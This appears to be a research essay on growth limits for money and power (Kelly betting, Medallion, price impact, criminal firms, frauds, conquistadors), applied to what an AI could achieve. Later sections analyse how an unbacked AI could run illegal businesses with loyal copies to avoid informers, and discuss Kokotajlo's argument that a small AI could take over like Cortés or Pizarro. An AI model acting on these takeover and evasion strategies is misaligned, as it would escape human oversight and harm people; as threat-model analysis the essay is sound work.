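which is largest when f = 2p − 1. A gambler who wins 55% of the time should stake 10%.

The same reasoning applies to investments, where the trader can also borrow to bet more than the money in hand. Brockwell (2023), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, illustrated the danger with a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain, which leaves an investor 1% down. If borrowing doubles both moves, the investor ends up 4% down. Doubling the bet doubles the average gain but quadruples this penalty. Let μ be the investment's average yearly return, σ its yearly volatility (the standard deviation of its returns), r the interest rate, and k the amount invested as a multiple of the investor's own money. The money then grows at an average logarithmic rate of

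r + k(μ − r) − k²σ²/2

The best choice is k = (μ − r)/σ², and it gives a growth rate of

r + S²/2, where S = (μ − r)/σ

S is the Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of a trader's skill. It is the average return above the interest rate, divided by the volatility. Ignoring interest, a trader with S = 2 multiplies their money by e², or about 7.4, in a year and doubles it every four months. With S = 3, the money multiplies by 90 in a year. The growth rate depends on the square of S, so a modest improvement in skill greatly increases the final sum.

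Few people could bear to follow the Kelly rule in full. Brockwell's earlier draft, *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021), simulated the rule with American shares and bonds from 2001 to 2021. The simulated portfolio grew from $100,000 to $3 million, but lost 90% of its value between December 2007 and March 2009. Thorp's (2006) handbook chapter on blackjack, sports betting and the stock market recommended staking roughly half the Kelly amount. This keeps three quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting money from one in two to one in eight. An AI might tolerate losses better than a person, but it would face the same danger of overrating its edge and so staking too much. Staking twice the Kelly amount reduces long-run growth to zero, interest aside.

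The formula also leaves out costs. One of the assumptions Thorp listed is that the trader's own orders don't move prices. He also warned that successful trading systems attract more money, which pushes their returns down towards the average.

### The Medallion fund

The best trading record known belongs to Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, the firm of the mathematician James Simons. Before fees, it returned an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, as Whyte (2020) reported in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*. The fund holds thousands of positions at a time, some briefly and others for up to a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its trades.

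Kelly's formula shows how valuable such a small edge can be. For a gambler who wins 50.75% of even-money bets, the best stake is 1.5% of his money each time, which doubles it about every 6,200 bets. A hundred thousand separate bets, made one after another, would double it about sixteen times. Medallion's trades overlap and often depend on the same events, so they are worth much less than the same number of separate bets, but the fund makes millions of them.

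Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calculated that $100 invested in 1988 and left to grow at Medallion's returns before fees would have become $398.7 million by the end of 2018, compared with $1,910 in the stock market. An investor who had known every month whether shares would beat government bills, and had switched between them accordingly, would have turned the same $100 into only $331,288. Cornell could find no risk that explained Medallion's returns, so he called them the ultimate counterexample to the efficient market theory, which holds that prices already reflect what is known.

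Others found the returns less strange. Gregory Zuckerman, who published them in a book about Simons, pointed to cheap borrowing, better data and a willingness to limit the fund's size. Campbell Harvey of Duke University suspected that trading costs were very low, and noted that employees rarely leave, so the firm's methods stay secret. A hedge fund consultant objected to comparing Medallion with an ordinary investment. The consultant considered it a technology business that needs some capital but not a lot, which is partly why its percentage returns look so high.

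Nobody could have actually made the $398.7 million, also because Renaissance has accepted no outside money into Medallion since 1993 and pays out nearly all the profits. Between 2010 and 2018 the fund returned more than 29% after fees every year, yet it stayed at about $10 billion. If the $10 billion had grown at 29% for those nine years, it would have reached about $100 billion. At the 63% compound rate implied by Cornell's calculation, it would exceed a year's world output after about 19 years. Rekenthaler (2017), who used a smaller figure of $3.5 billion for the fund's size in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, asked why it wasn't yet large enough to buy Saudi Arabia. The reason is that the payouts kept the fund small enough to trade well.

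Once profits leave the fund, the yearly return no longer measures how fast anyone's wealth compounds. In *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, Guo and Liu (2024) instead used the fund's size and trading profits to estimate a compound return of 32.6% before fees. Simons's own wealth grew by 25.6% a year over 33 years, doubling about every three years. Shares in Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, rose slightly faster, by about 27% a year from 1964 to 1998, according to Thorp. Buffett's yearly returns were far lower than Medallion's, but Berkshire could keep reinvesting them.

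Renaissance also runs larger funds that accept outside money, and their results are ordinary. Two of them returned 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, when Medallion returned 76%. In early 2020 three such funds trailed Medallion by 17 to 19 percentage points, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020). These funds follow different strategies from Medallion's, so the comparison isn't a clean test of how Medallion's methods would perform with more money. But if those methods had worked with larger sums, Renaissance would have had good reason to use them in the larger funds.

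The 2021 draft of Brockwell's paper used the Kelly formula in reverse to estimate Medallion's skill from its returns. The returns fit a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7 and stakes of only 7% of the Kelly amount. With full Kelly stakes, the same Sharpe ratio would multiply money about 40 times a year. The draft treats the low stakes as a choice to limit risk, which is probably part of the explanation. Price impact, which occurs when a trader's own orders move the price against them, would have ruled out the larger stakes anyway.

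### Why trading profit has a ceiling

Suppose a forecast earns e on average for each dollar traded, before costs. A trader who buys shares worth Q dollars pushes the price up while buying, and pays on average an extra

Yσ√(Q/V)

per dollar. Here V is the value of the shares that change hands in a day, σ is now the daily volatility, and Y is a constant near 1. The total profit is

P(Q) = Q × [e − Yσ√(Q/V)]

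The gain from the forecast grows in proportion to Q, but the cost grows as Q to the power 3/2, so at some size an extra dollar costs more than it earns. Setting the derivative of P to zero gives that size:

Q* = V × (2e/3Yσ)²

Price impact then uses up exactly two thirds of the edge, and the largest possible profit is

P* = eQ*/3 = (4/27) × V × e³/(Yσ)²

Neither formula contains the trader's own capital. Once a trader can afford an order of size Q*, more money adds nothing.

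The table shows this calculation for a forecast worth 0.1%, a share with 2% daily volatility, $10 billion in daily trading and Y = 1.

| Order size | Gain from the forecast | Cost of price impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |
| $5 million | $5,000 | $2,236 | $2,764 |
| $11.1 million | $11,111 | $7,407 | $3,704 |
| $20 million | $20,000 | $17,889 | $2,111 |
| $25 million | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
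| $50 million | $50,000 | $70,711 | −$20,711 |

A trader who could make the best trade on each of 250 trading days would earn about $926,000 a year. That is a return of 8% on $11.1 million but only 0.9% on $100 million. Below the ceiling, reinvested profits make the next day's profit larger. Above it, the trader's income is fixed, so wealth grows by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage.

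This income is the strategy's capacity measured as profit, and Medallion's results fit the pattern. A return of 76% on $10 billion is about $7.6 billion. Earning that would take about 8,200 opportunities like the one in the table every trading day. Medallion holds thousands of positions, but very few shares trade $10 billion a day, so the fund must have had larger edges or lower costs than the example assumes.

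### Tests of the square-root law

The derivation depends on impact growing with the square root of the order's size. If impact grew in direct proportion to size, the ceiling would be lower for large edges, and if it levelled off quickly, there might be no practical ceiling. The best test comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify every trading account, for all liquid shares, from 2012 to 2019. They treated a run of purchases or sales by one account as a single large order and measured how far the price moved. Across 2,299 datasets, one for each share in each of two periods, impact grew as size to the power 0.489 on average. After they corrected for a small bias in their method, the average was 0.500.

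The exponent varied slightly from stock to stock, but hardly more than random error would produce. It was also close to one half when measured separately for each of the 1,293 most active trading accounts. These accounts presumably differed widely in skill and method, so an AI's orders would probably follow the same law.

More recent work suggests this is because buying moves the price whatever the buyer knows, and not only because other traders infer that a large buyer knows something. A trader who hides the reason for an order may therefore still bear most of the cost. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), also based on Tokyo data, found the square-root pattern even in the small orders that make up a large one, and argued that it arises mechanically from the way a market absorbs orders. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assigned real trades to imaginary traders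 at random and still found the pattern, both for futures on a European share index and for seven shares in Paris.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the law on Apple's shares over 178 trading days. A square root fitted the data better than a straight line or a logarithm. This is weaker evidence than the Tokyo survey, because trades had to be grouped into orders by guesswork and the exponent was fixed at one half when Y was estimated.

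The value of Y is less certain than the shape of the curve. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 across shares, while the Apple study found 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. Because the ceiling depends on 1/Y², it is about six times higher with 0.34 than with 0.84. These figures measure how far the price has moved by the end of an order. The trader's average extra cost is lower because the early purchases are cheaper, and it is about two thirds of the final move if the price follows the square-root curve throughout. But the trader pays again when selling. Together, these two corrections raise the Tokyo figure from 0.84 to 1.1 for the round trip.

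The law also gives a rough estimate of what cashing out would cost a founder. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a company, as Larry Ellison does of Oracle, and 0.5% of its shares change hands each day. The holding equals 80 days of trading. With a daily volatility of 2% and Y = 1, selling it would lower the price by about 18%. No test covers orders nearly this large, and news that a founder was selling everything would probably lower the price more than the orders themselves.

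### What would raise the ceiling for an AI

Better forecasts raise the maximum profit steeply, because it grows with the cube of the edge. In the example, a forecast worth 0.2% instead of 0.1% would justify an order four times as large and earn eight times as much, about $29,600 a day. An AI that forecast much better than existing traders could therefore make far more money than they do.

Even perfect foresight would earn a limited profit. A trader who always knew the next day's price could earn about 2%, the daily volatility, on each dollar. The formula then gives a profit of $30 million a day from the share in the example, or $7.4 billion a year, which is about 0.3% of the value traded in that share. If $1 trillion changed hands each day across many such markets, perfect foresight in all of them would be worth about $740 billion a year, or 0.6% of world output. This estimate applies the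 square-root law well beyond the range in which it was tested, since the AI would account for 44% of all trading. It also ignores that the traders losing money would soon trade less. Still, the limit is high enough that capacity alone doesn't rule out a very large fortune.

Running more copies of an AI on the same forecast does not increase the total profit. If two copies each placed the order that would be best for a single trader, unaware of each other, together they would earn $1,271, less than the $3,704 one would earn alone. Three copies would together lose $5,157. Copies that coordinated could avoid the loss, but they would have to share the same $3,704. The same applies to separate funds that rent the same AI model and draw the same conclusions from it. Harvey expected something similar to happen to Medallion eventually, as other firms discovered its methods and their trading eliminated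 the profits.

Copies that discover different things are much more useful. Four equally good forecasts with independent errors can be combined into one with about twice the edge, and so eight times the profit. Copies can also look for opportunities in other markets, each with its own ceiling. An AI that could study every share, bond, currency and commodity at once would have an advantage over a firm that must hire a specialist for each, as long as the markets didn't all move together.

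Forecasting further ahead also increases the amount a trader can profitably invest. Prices typically move ten times as far in 100 days as in one day, so an equally good forecast is worth 1% instead of 0.1%. The most profitable order in the example becomes 100 times larger, at $1.1 billion, and earns $3.7 million over 100 days, or ten times as much per day. But it requires 100 times as much capital, so the daily percentage return falls to a tenth. Slow strategies can therefore absorb much more money at lower returns, which helps explain why Berkshire could keep compounding when Medallion couldn't. An AI would also take longer to learn whether its long-range forecasts were any good.

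The contests in which AI models have traded small accounts can't test these limits, because small orders barely move prices. The limits might not matter to an AI that needed only enough money to rent computers, since a hundred opportunities like the one in the table would bring in $93 million a year. An AI without a backer would have more trouble opening accounts and borrowing. Medallion's returns depended partly on loans, and its lenders knew the firm and could sue it. An AI with a backer could borrow on similar terms, but its owner would have the same problem as Renaissance's employees, whose payouts, Rekenthaler observed, will probably earn much less elsewhere than they did in Medallion.

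## Criminal enterprises and frauds

Research on illegal businesses mostly suggests that they don't grow faster than legal ones. Criminals don't pay taxes or wait for licences, and they can take money without the owner's consent. But breaking the law also cuts a business off from courts, banks and open advertising, which large firms depend on.

### Why illegal firms stay small

In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter studied three trades that the Mafia supposedly controlled: bookmaking, loansharking and the "numbers", an illegal lottery. Police files, confiscated records and interviews with informants showed many small firms, often marginal and short-lived. Reuter traced this to the threat of police intervention and the lack of contracts that a court would enforce, an argument he developed in a 1985 essay for the National Institute of Justice, *The Organization of Illegal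 Markets*.

Employees are a danger to an illegal firm because they know what it has done and often what it will do next. Police usually let a minor figure off in return for evidence against a more important one, so every employee is a possible witness. If each of n employees independently has a chance p of informing in a given year, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)^n

If each employee has a 1% chance of informing in a given year, a firm of ten people has a 90% chance of getting through the year without an informer. A firm of a hundred has a 37% chance, and a firm of a thousand about 1 in 23,000. The 1% is invented and real employees influence one another, but the chance of avoiding an informer falls quickly with size for any plausible rate. The owner can make informing less likely by paying more, employing relatives or frightening people. Reuter pointed out that even fear costs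 money, because employees want extra pay for the risk that the boss will punish them for someone else's disloyalty.

An illegal firm also can't sue a supplier who takes its money and delivers nothing. Bringing the supplier into the firm would make deliveries more reliable, but it would add another employee who knows a lot about the business. Reuter observed that heroin importers, wholesalers and retailers mostly remained separate businesses. Heroin could sell for up to 100 times its production cost, but most of that margin went to the many people who handled it, as payment for their time and risk.

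Reuter thought the shortage of outside capital was possibly the most important limit. A lender wants audited accounts, collateral it can seize and a borrower that will outlast its founder, and an illegal firm can offer none of these. Careful criminals can't prove that they are careful, so lenders charge everyone the rate they would charge a reckless borrower, and the careful ones stop borrowing. The firm then has to fund its growth from its own profits. OpenAI, which relied on investors to cover its losses, could not have grown that way.

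A criminal firm can't safely promote its name, because advertising that reaches customers also alerts the police. Its customers are therefore loyal to individual dealers, and the firm has little to sell when its founder retires or goes to prison. That gives it roughly one criminal career in which to grow. Good staff are also scarce. An undercover policeman who rose rapidly in an illegal lottery business attributed his rise to turning up on time.

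Some criminal organisations have nevertheless grown very large, and Reuter allowed for two kinds of exception. First, outside capital matters less in a trade like heroin importing, where one successful deal might double a dealer's money, than in a numbers business, which needed reserves of perhaps six months' gross earnings. Second, a criminal could hold a monopoly where one corrupt police force had sole authority, because the police could arrest all the competitors. Miami's bookmakers worked under such an arrangement around 1950. By 1970, however, at least three agencies besides the city's police could investigate gambling in New York, so nobody could sell complete protection there.

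In *Organized Crime* (2020), Reuter and Tonry still held that criminal organisations are "not enormously profitable", but they accepted that in some times and places such groups control markets and people's lives, much as states do elsewhere.

### Four criminal enterprises

Evidence about criminal enterprises comes mainly from investigations, so it leaves out criminals the police never noticed. This is roughly the opposite of the bias in a list of record-breaking companies, which leaves out the failures. Estimates of the enterprises' size are also unreliable, since prosecutors and boastful criminals both have reasons to exaggerate.

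The Medellín cartel was an alliance of Colombian cocaine exporters. Police arrested its best-known member, Pablo Escobar, in 1976 with about 18 kilograms of cocaine. In March 1984 they raided a complex of the cartel's jungle laboratories and found 13.8 tonnes. That is nearly ten doublings in eight years, or one every ten months, though it compares one smuggler's load with the stock of several exporters. *Forbes* magazine included Escobar in its first international list of billionaires in 1987 and later put his fortune at about $3 billion.

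The cartel protected itself by bribing officials and murdering those who refused, including Colombia's justice minister in 1984. Reuter had warned that a reputation for violence also draws police attention, and the killings helped turn the Colombian and American governments against the cartel. Escobar surrendered in 1991 on terms that kept him out of American courts, escaped a year later, and died in a police raid in December 1993.

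Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs, had no such protection. Ross Ulbricht opened it in early 2011, and the FBI closed it in October 2013. Prosecutors first put its sales at about $1.2 billion and its commissions at $79.8 million. As Ormsby explained in *About this $1.2 billion crap…*, these figures used the October 2013 exchange rate for every bitcoin, although much of the trade took place when bitcoins were far cheaper. Evidence at Ulbricht's trial, reported by IBTimes UK, supported lower totals of $213.8 million in sales and $13.17 million in commissions. The average bitcoin spent on the site was worth about $22 when it was spent, compared with $126 in the first calculation.

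Silk Road built a brand, with 115,391 buyer accounts and 3,748 seller accounts. Because its users could not take disputes to court, it published customers' reviews and held each buyer's money until the goods arrived. But its commissions of $13 million in under three years were modest for a successful start-up, and Ulbricht was legally responsible for far more than he had earned. According to Motherboard's *The Government Tells Ross Ulbricht He Owes Them $183,961,921*, prosecutors demanded the value of all the drugs and false documents sold on the site, about 14 times its commissions. A judge sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

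Conti was a ransomware group that locked organisations' files and demanded payment to restore them. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022) traced it to a gang of attackers who had at first treated Conti as one of several separate projects. Its human resources department constantly interviewed recruits (Krebs on Security, 2022). Some employees didn't know they worked for criminals, and *Money Over Morals* (2023) examines the problems this caused their managers. According to figures in Krebs on Security, the group made at least $180 million in 2021, or around $2 million per person, with a staff that varied between 65 and just over 100.

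Conti's main protection was probably its location in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that some of the group's messages also showed links to the Russian government. In February 2022 Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian researcher responded by publishing almost two years of its internal chats. Conti closed down that May, though many of its members joined other gangs. A single leaker had done the kind of damage that Reuter expected from informers.

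The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are a much larger business. Trafficked workers in guarded buildings, mostly in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, win the trust of strangers online and persuade them to put money into fake investments. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023.

American prosecutors allege that Chen Zhi, the founder of a Cambodian conglomerate called Prince Group, ran at least ten such compounds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) dates the schemes from about 2015 and reports an associate's boast that in 2018 the group was making over $30 million a day from scams and related activities. That would be about $11 billion a year, which is a third or more of Cambodia's GDP and nearly twice the $5.8 billion in cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI's complaint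 centre recorded for 2024 (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*). The associate was probably exaggerating, or counting all the money that passed through the group's gambling sites. Chinese state media date the scam compounds only from 2020, after several years of online gambling (Global Times' *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* (2026)).

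The seized money is easier to measure. In October 2025 the United States announced that it held 127,271 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion, which it described as the proceeds and instruments of Chen's crimes. The coins had been worth about $3.5 billion in December 2020, when someone took them from LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business linked to Chen, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026). Over three quarters of the $15 billion therefore came from the later rise in bitcoin's price. By March 2026 the coins' value had fallen to about $9 billion.

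If the prosecutors are right about the source of the coins, Prince Group accumulated $3.5 billion in about six years. Starting from an assumed $1 million, its money would have doubled about every six months, slightly faster than OpenAI's run rate has since 2023. Part of that growth reflects bitcoin's steep rise during 2020. Chen denies the charges, and his lawyers say nothing connects the coins to any crime. ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure* found that some of the frauds prosecutors described most specifically took place after the coins had stopped moving, and that a photograph meant to illustrate the group's violence came from an unrelated story about a medical mishap.

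The indictment attributes the group's long survival to bribery. It describes a ledger with hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases, including a yacht worth over $3 million for a senior foreign official. This protection failed when larger states applied pressure. Cambodia sent Chen to China less than three months after American and British sanctions, and two associates had also been sent there by June 2026. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Chen could face the death penalty. A court in the British Virgin Islands has also put provisional liquidators in charge of Prince Group companies there, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

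| Enterprise | Start | Peak | Time to peak | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín cartel | 1976, the year of Escobar's arrest | Late 1980s, when Escobar had about $3 billion | About 12 years | Escobar died in 1993 |
| Silk Road | Early 2011 | $213.8 million in total sales by October 2013 | Under 3 years | The FBI closed it in 2013 |
| Conti | 2020 | At least $180 million in revenue in 2021 | Under 2 years | Leak in February 2022, closure in May |
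| Prince Group (alleged) | About 2015 | At least $3.5 billion in bitcoin in December 2020 | About 6 years | Sanctions in 2025, Chen in Chinese custody from January 2026 |

None of these enterprises clearly grew faster than the fastest legal companies, and they stopped growing at a much smaller size. On an average day in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic booked about as much revenue as Conti is known to have made in all of 2021.

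### Large thefts

Theft can produce a large sum far faster than any of these businesses. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, in an attack the FBI attributed to North Korea. The theft is usually described as the largest on record. LuBian lost more, $3.5 billion, but an analyst quoted by Bloomberg Government said it was still unclear whether that was a hack, an inside job or a government operation.

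Such thefts don't compound, because having $1.5 billion does little to help a thief find another exchange with an equally serious weakness. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025, about three quarters of it from Bybit. Without Bybit, they would have stolen well below the roughly $1.3 billion they took in 2024. A theft can still supply the starting capital for something that does compound, which saves the thief many doublings.

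### Wealth that nobody earned

Frauds can appear to grow faster than any real business, because they don't have to earn anything. Charles Ponzi began in Boston in December 1919 with $150, according to a 1924 US Supreme Court judgment. He promised lenders a 50% profit, supposedly from trading international postal coupons, and usually paid them after 45 days. Within eight months he had taken in $9.58 million. Counted as growth from $150, that is 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. Anthropic's revenue took more than two months to double even in its fastest quarter.

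Ponzi had made no investments and was paying earlier lenders with later lenders' money. If everyone withdrew after 45 days, he had to take in at least 1.5 times as much in each 45-day period as in the one before, so his intake had to double every 77 days and grow 27-fold in a year. By July 1920 he was taking in about $1 million a week. To still be operating two years later, he would have needed over $700 million a week by then, around two fifths of American output at the time. He stopped accepting money on 26 July, during an official investigation. A week later a newspaper published a former employee's account of his insolvency, and by 9 August his main bank account was overdrawn.

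A fraud that promises less can last much longer. Bernard Madoff reported returns of roughly 10% to 12% a year, enough to double a balance in six or seven years, and most clients left their supposed profits with him. By his own account, the fraud ran from the early 1990s until December 2008. His clients' final statements showed about $65 billion, but they had actually lost less than $20 billion. During the financial crisis they asked for about $7 billion back, and he had only a few hundred million dollars left. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities, and the FBI arrested him the next day.

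FTX was partly a real business, a cryptocurrency exchange with about $1 billion of revenue in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019, and investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. FTX secretly passed customers' deposits to his trading firm, Alameda Research. On 2 November 2022 a news report raised doubts about Alameda's finances. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its holding of FTX's digital token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues later testified against him, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

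A fraud has to turn its apparent wealth into real assets while people still believe in it, whereas an honest company still has customers and profits after its share price falls. Courts may then take the fraud's proceeds back. For example, Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake for over $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

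### What would change for an unbacked AI

Reuter's limits would apply differently to an AI that broke the law without an owner's consent, because it could use copies of itself in place of most employees. If the copies share its aims and never inform on one another, p in the formula is zero, and a thousand copies carry no more risk of betrayal than one. The AI could then bring more stages of its business inside one organisation, which Reuter's heroin dealers didn't dare to do. Its copies would also outlast any single arrest or raid, so the business wouldn't have to end with its founder.

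Copies tend to react to the same situation in the same way, so whatever persuaded one copy to inform on the others might persuade hundreds. Investigators who seized a copy could question it as often as they liked and learn from it how the others were likely to behave. The copies would also have to exchange messages, and leaked messages were enough to expose Conti.

Being unable to use the courts would hurt an unbacked AI more than it hurts a human criminal. A landlord or data centre could keep the AI's deposit and shut it out. Silk Road's practice of holding payments until delivery worked for parcels, but it is harder to apply to computers the AI needs for months, since the supplier can switch them off at any time. A successful criminal can also move profits into legal assets, as Reuter noted, but an AI without legal standing can't.

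Borrowing would be just as difficult. Some lending programs on cryptocurrency networks need no court or bank, but they typically demand collateral worth more than the loan, so they can't turn a small fortune into a large one. An AI would hardly need outside capital if its business could double its money in each deal, but it would need it if the business had to build a factory.

The limit on advertising would probably be weaker for an AI than for a drug dealer. An AI can do ordinary legal work, such as programming, which clients have no reason to report. But it couldn't openly build a reputation as an AI without an owner, so any goodwill would belong to a borrowed or invented identity and might disappear if clients learned the truth.

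Relying on human helpers would bring back the risks that an AI avoids by using copies of itself. The AI would need people to hold accounts, sign leases and deal with officials, and the largest criminal enterprises also relied on protectors in government. A government that protected the AI would want something in return, and might end up as its backer. The other helpers would have little loyalty to a program and could inform on it. If each person had a 1% chance of informing in a given year, an AI with a thousand loyal copies and a hundred human helpers would have a 37% chance of getting through the year without an informer, the same as a gang of a hundred people.

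## Small groups that seized large territories

Every business described so far, legal or illegal, operated under governments that could tax it, protect it or shut it down. A conqueror escapes that limit by taking over the government. A few small groups have done this within two or three years, though historians dispute how much of the conquering they did themselves. Many of the early accounts come from the conquerors, who hoped their king would reward them.

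Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three of these groups to argue that an AI starting with few resources would not have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. It therefore would not need the almost godlike technology that a common picture of AI takeover assumes. The three conquerors had tiny forces and only modest advantages in technology, strategy and diplomacy. They knew little about the places they attacked and often fought their own countrymen. Kokotajlo argued that each still controlled a large region within a few years.

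### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, was an island city of more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city that November as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. The inhabitants drove him out the next summer, and he lost many of his men. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 75,000 native warriors. The city surrendered in August.

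Francisco Pizarro landed in Peru in May 1532 and marched inland with 168 soldiers to meet Atahualpa, the ruler of the even larger Inca Empire. He promised Atahualpa a peaceful meeting, then ambushed his party and took him prisoner. For months Pizarro gave orders through his captive and collected an enormous ransom in gold. He then executed Atahualpa, and in November 1533 he occupied the capital, Cuzco.

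Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's outposts in Asia, usually had about a thousand men and received more help from home. He planned to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, and he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. His attacks on Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, failed in 1507 and 1508, and according to the Encyclopaedia Iranica other campaigns kept him from returning until 1515. Aden, which guards the Red Sea, was too strongly defended for him to take, according to About the North's *Afonso de Albuquerque*. Kokotajlo was therefore too generous in writing that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

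Kokotajlo thought better technology was only part of the explanation. Spanish guns were slow to reload, and some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. The Spanish probably also owed their success to experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from another continent. Some military historians give equipment far more weight and argue that horses, steel and disciplined formations gave any Old World army an overwhelming advantage in the Americas. If they are right, Mexico and Peru are poor evidence of what a modest advantage can do.

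### Allies, disease and civil war

Fewer than 1% of the attackers of Tenochtitlán in 1521 were Spanish, according to the historian Matthew Restall in Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, though Macmillan's figures imply slightly more than 1%. Many of the other attackers had been Aztec subjects. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the empire for decades. Its warriors fought Cortés when he arrived and then joined him, adding 10,000 to 20,000 men to his 500, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Tlaxcala also supplied food, local knowledge and a refuge. The archaeologist David Carballo considers the conquest impossible without native help in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021).

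Cortés could not count on his allies. In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of his company at the time, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allied warriors then went home and returned only in July, when the defenders were retreating.

Cortés's army grew from 500 to about 76,000 in the 25 months between his landing and the final siege. It doubled every three and a half months, about as fast as Anthropic's run rate grew. But the number of Spaniards doubled only once. Almost all the growth came from warriors whom other cities had already trained and armed.

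Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial and treats winning them over as part of the conquerors' skill. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The conqueror wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle, so never has to defeat everyone at once.

But the allies had their own plans. Restall argues that when Tenochtitlán fell, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were the cities best placed to dominate the region, and that a thousand Spaniards were far from controlling Mexico. Fighting continued for another 26 years, and Tlaxcala kept partial self-government for the rest of the century. Kokotajlo's remark that Cortés ruled the region within two years is therefore too strong. Cortés had broken the empire's centre by then, but Spain needed decades to establish firm control.

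Several readers of Kokotajlo's post thought it neglected disease. Washington State Magazine's *Resilient cultures* (2003) reports that Native Americans had no resistance to smallpox, measles or influenza, and that their population fell to 5–10% of its earlier level in the first 150 years of contact. If disease was the main cause of the conquests, they are better evidence of the danger of engineered pandemics than of what a small, clever group can do.

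Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had already allied with Tlaxcala and seized Moctezuma before smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, and that the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Even if it had killed 90% of the population, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Albuquerque had no help from disease, as DiBiasio (2016) noted in *Conquerors*, a review of Roger Crowley's history of the Portuguese in Asia.

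The critics answered that a society that loses 90% of its people becomes far less than a tenth as strong, because its chain of command collapses. But the 90% figure covers 150 years of repeated epidemics, and Cortés's war lasted just over two years. Smallpox greatly helped him during the siege by devastating the crowded city. It may have helped even more afterwards, as Kokotajlo also suggested, by weakening the allies who could otherwise have driven the Spaniards out.

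In Peru, disease did much of its damage by setting off a civil war. An epidemic, possibly of smallpox, spread ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor and his heir, and two of his other sons then fought over the throne. One of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when Pizarro arrived, so his brother's supporters had reason to welcome his capture. Kokotajlo at one point limited the argument to "times of chaos & disruption", but removed the caveat after reading three long histories, including the 1,400-page nineteenth-century work discussed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. The caveat was worth keeping because all three conquerors relied on local conflicts, but it narrows the argument only a little, since most large states have internal enemies.

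Critics also objected that Albuquerque took ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo saw little difference, since Albuquerque still beat much larger forces and Malacca was itself a state. But ports gave the Portuguese control of trade, not the taxes and soldiers of the interior. Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a review of recent research, reports that any military advantage the Portuguese had on land in western India did not let them take over large territories. More generally, *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to the Europeans' deference towards powerful states. Albuquerque's career is good evidence that a small force can seize valuable positions quickly, but not that it can seize a whole society without help from disease.

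### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo chose three successes and, when asked about failures, guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. No other American empire was as large as the Aztec or Inca empire, so there could be no failed attempts to conquer another of that size.

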